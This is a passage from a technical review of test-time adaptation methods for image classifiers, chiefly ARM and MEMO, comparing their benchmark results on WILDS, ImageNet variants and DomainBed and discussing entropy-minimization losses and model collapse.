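Zhang and colleagues summarize ARM's advantage over earlier methods as 1 to 4 points, which fairly describes the middle of the range but not its extremes. The best ARM version beat the best rival by 6.5 points on the worst rotation and by 0.2 points, which is within the noise, on the worst CIFAR-10-C damage. Choosing the best of three versions for each column also favors ARM. ARM-LL did worse than ERM on average on Tiny ImageNet-C, and ARM-CML did no better than ERM on average on CIFAR-10-C.

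The CIFAR-10-C result also depends on the details of the experiment. In the preprint, ARM beat the best competing method by 4.5 points on the worst kind of damage. That lead almost disappeared in the final version, for which the team reworked its code, tuned ARM and the competing methods further, and switched from a large network to a small one on this test set.

The best evidence for ARM's central idea comes from a test in which the team trained ARM-CML on batches that mixed all the domains. Accuracy on the worst rotation fell from 88.0% to 63.5%, well below ERM, and accuracy on the worst writer fell from 70.9% to 61.8%. The extra network was not enough without training on one domain at a time.

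ARM can also work when inputs arrive one by one. After $t$ inputs, ARM-CML updates its context with the next input $x$:

$$c \leftarrow \frac{t}{t+1}\,c + \frac{1}{t+1}\,f_{\text{cont}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{cont}}$ is the context network. It does not need to store earlier inputs. ARM-BN updates its means and variances in a similar way. Both came close to their full accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C within 50 images, although they had trained on batches of 100. On rotated MNIST they needed fewer than 10. The first few predictions still get little help.

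### Results on WILDS

The team tested ARM-BN on the five WILDS image classification and regression datasets below. The measure varies by dataset, but higher is always better. iWildCam uses a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones, Camelyon17 and RxRx1 use accuracy, and FMoW uses the lowest accuracy in any region. PovertyMap uses the correlation between predicted and measured wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.

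| Dataset | ERM | BN adaptation | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 70.3 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 32.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellites) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

RxRx1 is the clearest success for ARM. BN adaptation alone lowered accuracy by almost 10 points compared with ERM, but training the model for that adaptation produced a small gain instead. On Camelyon17, adaptation helped greatly, but ARM's training added no further benefit. ARM-BN did badly on FMoW, where its average accuracy was also 11 points below ERM's. Its higher score on PovertyMap, the other satellite dataset, varied too much between runs to count as an improvement.

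The mixed results may have arisen because a batch's mean and variance depend on what the pictures show as well as how they were taken. Each training run in RxRx1 contains one sample of every treatment, and Camelyon17 has equal numbers of patches with and without tumours. But wildlife cameras photograph different mixtures of animals, so rescaling could remove useful information along with differences in lighting. The paper did not test this explanation.

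### What ARM requires

The main objection to ARM is that it requires domain labels on the training data and, when making predictions, several inputs known to come from the same domain. ERM needs neither. Group DRO and CORAL need the domain labels but can predict on a single input.

These requirements are often easy to meet. A handwriting app can link each character to the user who wrote it and usually receives whole sentences, and hospitals record where their slides came from. ARM can process inputs one by one instead of waiting for a batch, but the inputs still have to come from the same domain. If the writer changed with every character, ARM would compute a misleading average.

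Zhang reports a partial solution for training data without domain labels, tested on rotated MNIST. The team trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images, to sort the training digits into 12 groups. It received the images and digit labels but not the rotations, and still learned to group the digits largely by rotation. ARM-CML trained on these groups reached 81.7% accuracy on the worst rotation, compared with 74.5% for ERM and 88.0% for ARM-CML with the true domains, so it kept about half of the gain over ERM. But rotation was unusually easy to discover because it was the only thing the team had varied on purpose. Photographs from two hospitals can differ in many ways, and only some of those differences may matter for the diagnosis.

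### An independent test

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) included ARM in DomainBed, a comparison of fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each algorithm the same amount of tuning and trained 58,000 models in all. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. CORAL had the highest average score, despite its poor results on WILDS.

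Zhang describes ARM-CML's performance on most of these datasets as "middling". The exception was Colored MNIST, where it beat ERM and all the earlier methods. The task is to sort coloured digits into two classes. Colour predicts the class better than the digit's shape does, but the relationship between colour and class changes from domain to domain. Most methods are designed to ignore colour, whereas an adaptive model can in principle infer the domain from a batch and then use colour correctly.

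In an earlier version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the domain affects an image's correct label. In the others, the domain probably changes only how the images look. Zhang argues that this is why adaptation helped so little on those datasets. The argument fits the theory, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because adaptation helped with damaged photographs, and fog does not change a photograph's correct label either.

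Zhang also points out that DomainBed's datasets have only three to six domains each, while the ARM test sets have between 14 and a few hundred. Each domain is in effect a single example of how to adapt, so a model trained on only a few may learn those particular domains instead of how to adapt to new ones. If so, ARM should do better on the DomainBed tasks with more training domains, even if the total number of images stayed the same.

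## Tests on single images: MEMO and what later studies found

The domain labels and related inputs that ARM needs are often unavailable, for example when someone downloads a finished model and needs to label one photograph straight away. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) proposed a method for this setting in *MEMO*, called marginal entropy minimization with one test point, and presented the final version at NeurIPS in 2022. The model must output probabilities and allow gradient updates, as standard deep networks do.

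### How MEMO works

Many models learn from altered copies of their training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. This training pushes them to give every copy the same label, and to do so confidently. On unfamiliar images they may stop doing this. MEMO tries to restore the behavior on the image at hand, which requires no label:

1. Make $B$ randomly altered copies of the image, $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_B$.
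2. Run the model on each copy, average the predictions, and compute the entropy of the average.
3. Take one gradient step on all the model's parameters to lower that entropy.
4. Use the adapted model to predict the label of the original image.

The changes last for one image only, and the next one starts from the original model. The averaged prediction and the loss are:

$$\bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}_i), \qquad \ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x)$$

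Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability across the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has photographed a dark line that is either a cable or the edge of a rug. The model gives the two labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one altered copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum entropy for two labels, 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model gives (0.9, 0.1) for both copies, the entropy of the average is 0.33 nats. The model is equally confident about each copy in both cases, so the loss penalizes disagreement between copies as well as uncertainty about each one.

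### Results on ImageNet

The main tests use three variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C damages the photographs in the same ways as CIFAR-10-C from the ARM tests, for example by adding fog. Its score, mean corruption error (mCE), averages the error over the kinds of damage, relative to the error of an older network called AlexNet. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and cartoons. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified them. The plain ResNet-50 in the table therefore has an error of 100%.

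The table also includes RVT*-small, a transformer designed to cope with distribution shift. Plain averaging, also called test-time augmentation, uses the averaged prediction as the answer and leaves the model unchanged. Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lowers the entropy of each prediction in a batch of inputs and adjusts only the normalization layers. In this comparison, it received 64 images at a time and kept its changes throughout the test. Each cell gives the scores on ImageNet-C (mCE), ImageNet-R (% error) and ImageNet-A (% error). Lower scores are better.

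| Method | Images used at once | ResNet-50 | RVT*-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 / 63.9 / 100.0 | 49.4 / 52.3 / 73.9 |
| Plain averaging | 1 | 77.9 / 61.3 / 98.4 | 53.0 / 49.0 / 68.9 |
| Batch normalization only | 1 | 71.4 / 61.1 / 99.4 | 48.0 / 51.1 / 74.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 / 58.8 / 99.1 | 40.6 / 43.8 / 69.8 |
| Batch normalization only | 256 | 61.6 / 59.7 / 99.8 | 44.3 / 51.0 / 78.3 |
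| Tent | 64 | 54.4 / 57.7 / 99.8 | 46.8 / 50.7 / 82.1 |

MEMO is the only method in the table that lowered the error in all six tests. Its largest gains were with the transformer, where it beat Tent on all three test sets despite using one image at a time.

With ResNet-50, Tent did far better than MEMO on ImageNet-C. A batch of foggy pictures contains much more information about the fog than one picture does. The pictures in ImageNet-A share no such feature, and Tent barely helped ResNet-50 on that dataset and made the transformer worse.

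Plain averaging beat MEMO on ImageNet-A with both models. Zhang acknowledges this in the dissertation, but argues that MEMO is more consistent, because averaging made results on ImageNet-C worse. But with a larger network pretrained on billions of Instagram images, MEMO did better on ImageNet-A, cutting the error from 54.9% to 43.2%, while averaging cut it only to 49.1%.

The headline figures for ResNet-50 also include the effect of an older method. By default, MEMO mixes the image's own mean and variance into the batch normalization layers, with a weight of 1/17. That alone lowered the ImageNet-C score by 5.3 points, and the rest of MEMO lowered it by only another 1.5, for a total of 6.8. On ImageNet-R, the older method improved the result by 2.8 points and the rest of MEMO by another 2.3.

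On smaller images, Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with test-time training, which needs a model that learned to predict image rotations during its original training. On CIFAR-10-C, test-time training reduced such a model's average error from 22.8% to 21.5%. MEMO reduced an ordinary model's average error from 22.5% to 19.6%, but plain averaging reached 19.9%.

### Confidence, agreement and cost

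MEMO's loss rewards both confidence and agreement. To find out which matters more, the team replaced it with the average of the copies' separate entropies, which rewards only confidence. With the transformer, this kept most of the benefit. The ImageNet-C score worsened only from 40.6 to 41.2 and the ImageNet-R error from 43.8% to 44.2%, while the ImageNet-A result improved by 0.1 points.

The team's other replacement loss, the cross entropy between the predictions for each pair of copies, was meant to reward agreement alone. It did slightly worse than MEMO on all three CIFAR-10 test sets. But this loss also rewards confidence, so the experiment does not show what agreement could achieve by itself. When two predictions are identical, their cross entropy is just their entropy, so two copies at (0.9, 0.1) have a loss of 0.33, while two at (0.5, 0.5) have a loss of 0.69.

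Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, later separated the two parts exactly. With $p_i$ for the prediction on copy $i$, the split is:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first term is the average entropy of the copies' predictions, and the second measures how far each prediction is from the average. They were concerned about adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the model. Some copies may still carry the attack, and forcing the others to agree with them can spread the mistake, so they dropped the second term. They argue that this term has little effect on ordinary images when the method keeps only confident copies, which is consistent with the small difference in the MEMO experiment.

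The copies also make MEMO slow. With ResNet-50 and 64 copies, it took 0.97 seconds per image, while adjusting batch normalization alone took 0.03. Most of that time went into making the copies one after another, so even just averaging the model's predictions across them took 0.77 seconds. Using four copies cut MEMO's time to 0.10 seconds and kept a significant part of the gain on ImageNet-R.

The copies made little difference for the plain ResNet-50. Minimizing the entropy of the prediction on the original image alone gave 70.4 on ImageNet-C, compared with 69.9 for MEMO. The gap was much larger for the transformer, at 47.9 compared with 40.6.

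### Prompt tuning and the need for a gradient step

Within a year, other researchers applied MEMO's loss to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can sort images into any categories a user describes, and the wording of the description, or prompt, affects its accuracy. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) treated the prompt as a set of adjustable numbers. Their method, TPT, makes altered copies of one image, keeps the copies with the most confident predictions, and takes one gradient step, changing only the prompt, to lower the entropy of their average prediction.

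TPT raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.6% on average, according to *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025). This supports MEMO's central idea, because the same loss helped a very different kind of model. But like MEMO, TPT has to process many copies of each image, and later work soon found alternatives that needed less computation. In *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) combined the copies' internal features without any gradient step, and reported that this was more accurate and much faster than prompt tuning.

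In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) used CLIP on ImageNet-A to measure the effect of each stage of this kind of method separately. Choosing which copies to keep accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, and how they were combined accounted for 2.13. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which was indistinguishable from no effect. They also cite a proof by Farina and colleagues that the step usually leaves the top label of the averaged prediction unchanged.

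The mathematics helps to explain this. Let $z_{jc}$ be the model's score for label $c$ on copy $j$, before it converts scores into probabilities. Lowering MEMO's loss pushes that score by:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\, p_{jc'} \log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{\bar{p}_{c'}}$$

In the cable example, where the copies give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is an exact tie. The logarithm is then zero, so the step does not push the predictions either way, even though the loss is at its maximum. If the second copy gives (0.2, 0.8) instead, the average becomes (0.55, 0.45), and the step pushes the predictions for both copies towards "cable" because that label is ahead in the average, whether or not it is correct.

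The formula also shows a conflict within TPT, which keeps only the most confident copies even though they have the least influence on the update. If the model assigns all the probability to one label for a copy, that copy contributes nothing to the gradient, because one of the two probabilities in every product is zero.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tested MEMO's gradient step, and it did not improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations. But MEMO's answer is its prediction on the original image, and the step can still change that answer if the original image and the average favour different labels. In the MEMO paper's tests, the adapted model clearly beat plain averaging on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The later work makes the gradient step look unnecessary for CLIP methods that answer with the average, and leaves its value in MEMO less certain.

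Confidence is also a poor guide to which copies to trust. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that when CLIP mislabeled an image but labeled at least one copy correctly, low entropy (high confidence) identified the correct copies no better than chance. Accounting for how much of the original picture each crop contained raised average accuracy over 15 datasets by about one point, though they could not explain why.

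### An independent benchmark

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the size of the gradient step, and researchers often choose them using test labels that a real user would not have. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared seven methods, including MEMO and Tent, under several ways of choosing settings. MEMO ranked fourth when they chose settings using test labels, but consistently first or second when they used criteria that need no test labels.

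The table shows accuracy in percent. "Best" means settings chosen with the test labels. The last column uses the settings that gave the lowest entropy, which can be measured without labels. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs, and DomainNet-126 contains images of objects in different visual styles.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent, best | MEMO, best | MEMO, lowest entropy |
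|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-C | 53.6 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 51.3 |

These results largely confirm the original ones. MEMO improved accuracy on four of the five datasets but lowered it on DomainNet-126, even with its best settings. Tent was again better than MEMO on ImageNet-C, here with ten images at a time. MEMO was also about ten times slower than the other methods.

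Cygert and colleagues warn that the altered copies may resemble the artificial damage in CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, which would give an unfair advantage. The MEMO team had tried to avoid this by using AugMix, a set of alterations that leaves out operations similar to the test damage. The gain on ImageNetV2 cannot come from this overlap, since that dataset has no artificially damaged photographs.

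MEMO stood out most for its stability. When settings were chosen by lowest entropy, Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 1.5%, far below the unadapted model's, while MEMO still reached 22.6%. Cygert and colleagues attribute this stability to the fact that MEMO returns to the original model after every image.

### Collapse and false confidence

Tent's failure is an example of collapse, in which a model confidently gives every input the same label. Such a model's predictions have almost zero entropy, so minimizing entropy can lead to collapse. Wang and colleagues had noted that a model can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the label it already rates most likely. They tried to prevent this by adapting to whole batches and changing few parameters.

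MEMO does the opposite on both counts, but it takes only one step and then discards the changes. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate from image to image in early experiments, the model tended to collapse. Discarding the changes is a substantial limitation because it prevents the model from learning from a long run of similar images.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, looked for a way to keep adapting without collapse. They tracked Tent on ImageNet-C's snowy pictures and found two warning signs: the model's scores grew rapidly, and its predictions increasingly favoured one label. Their method adds a small layer just before the model's final classifier and makes two predictions from the same features, $p^o$ with the layer and $p^r$ without it. The loss is:

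$$\mathcal{L} = H(p^o) + \alpha\, D(p^o \,\|\, p^r)$$

The first term rewards confidence, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes a difference between the two predictions. The update treats $p^r$ as fixed in the second term. The extra layer changes fastest when the data push the model toward collapse, which increases the penalty and slows the drift. In the paper's tests on image classifiers and language models, ZeroSiam was more stable than earlier methods. It needs no altered copies of the input, which makes it more practical than MEMO for a long stream of inputs, but it lacks MEMO's guarantee that a bad update on one image cannot affect the next.

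Another safeguard is to reject bad updates. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapted driving models to noisy or foggy camera images. They combined entropy with a check on whether the model's earlier plan matched where the car went, and discarded any update that made this match worse. They also kept the parameters close to a running average of past values.

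They tested the parts separately on a driving model called UniAD, using recorded drives with severe camera noise. Minimizing entropy alone undid 4.5% of the rise in predicted collisions caused by the noise. The complete method undid 34.8%, but when they removed its rejection rule, predicted collisions were slightly more frequent than with no adaptation. The study did not test MEMO, but its results suggest that entropy is a weak guide by itself when updates accumulate, and that an outside check such as the car's actual movement can make up for much of that weakness.

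A model can also become too confident without collapsing. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies confident wrong answers as a risk of tuning prompts on unlabelled data alone. MEMO's loss has the same risk. Error rates cannot reveal the problem, because they count a wrong label the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a correction for CLIP-style models. If adaptation has made a prediction less uncertain than the original model's, the method divides the scores by the smallest number that restores the original entropy. The labels stay in the same order, so the method can reduce confidence in a wrong answer without changing the answer.
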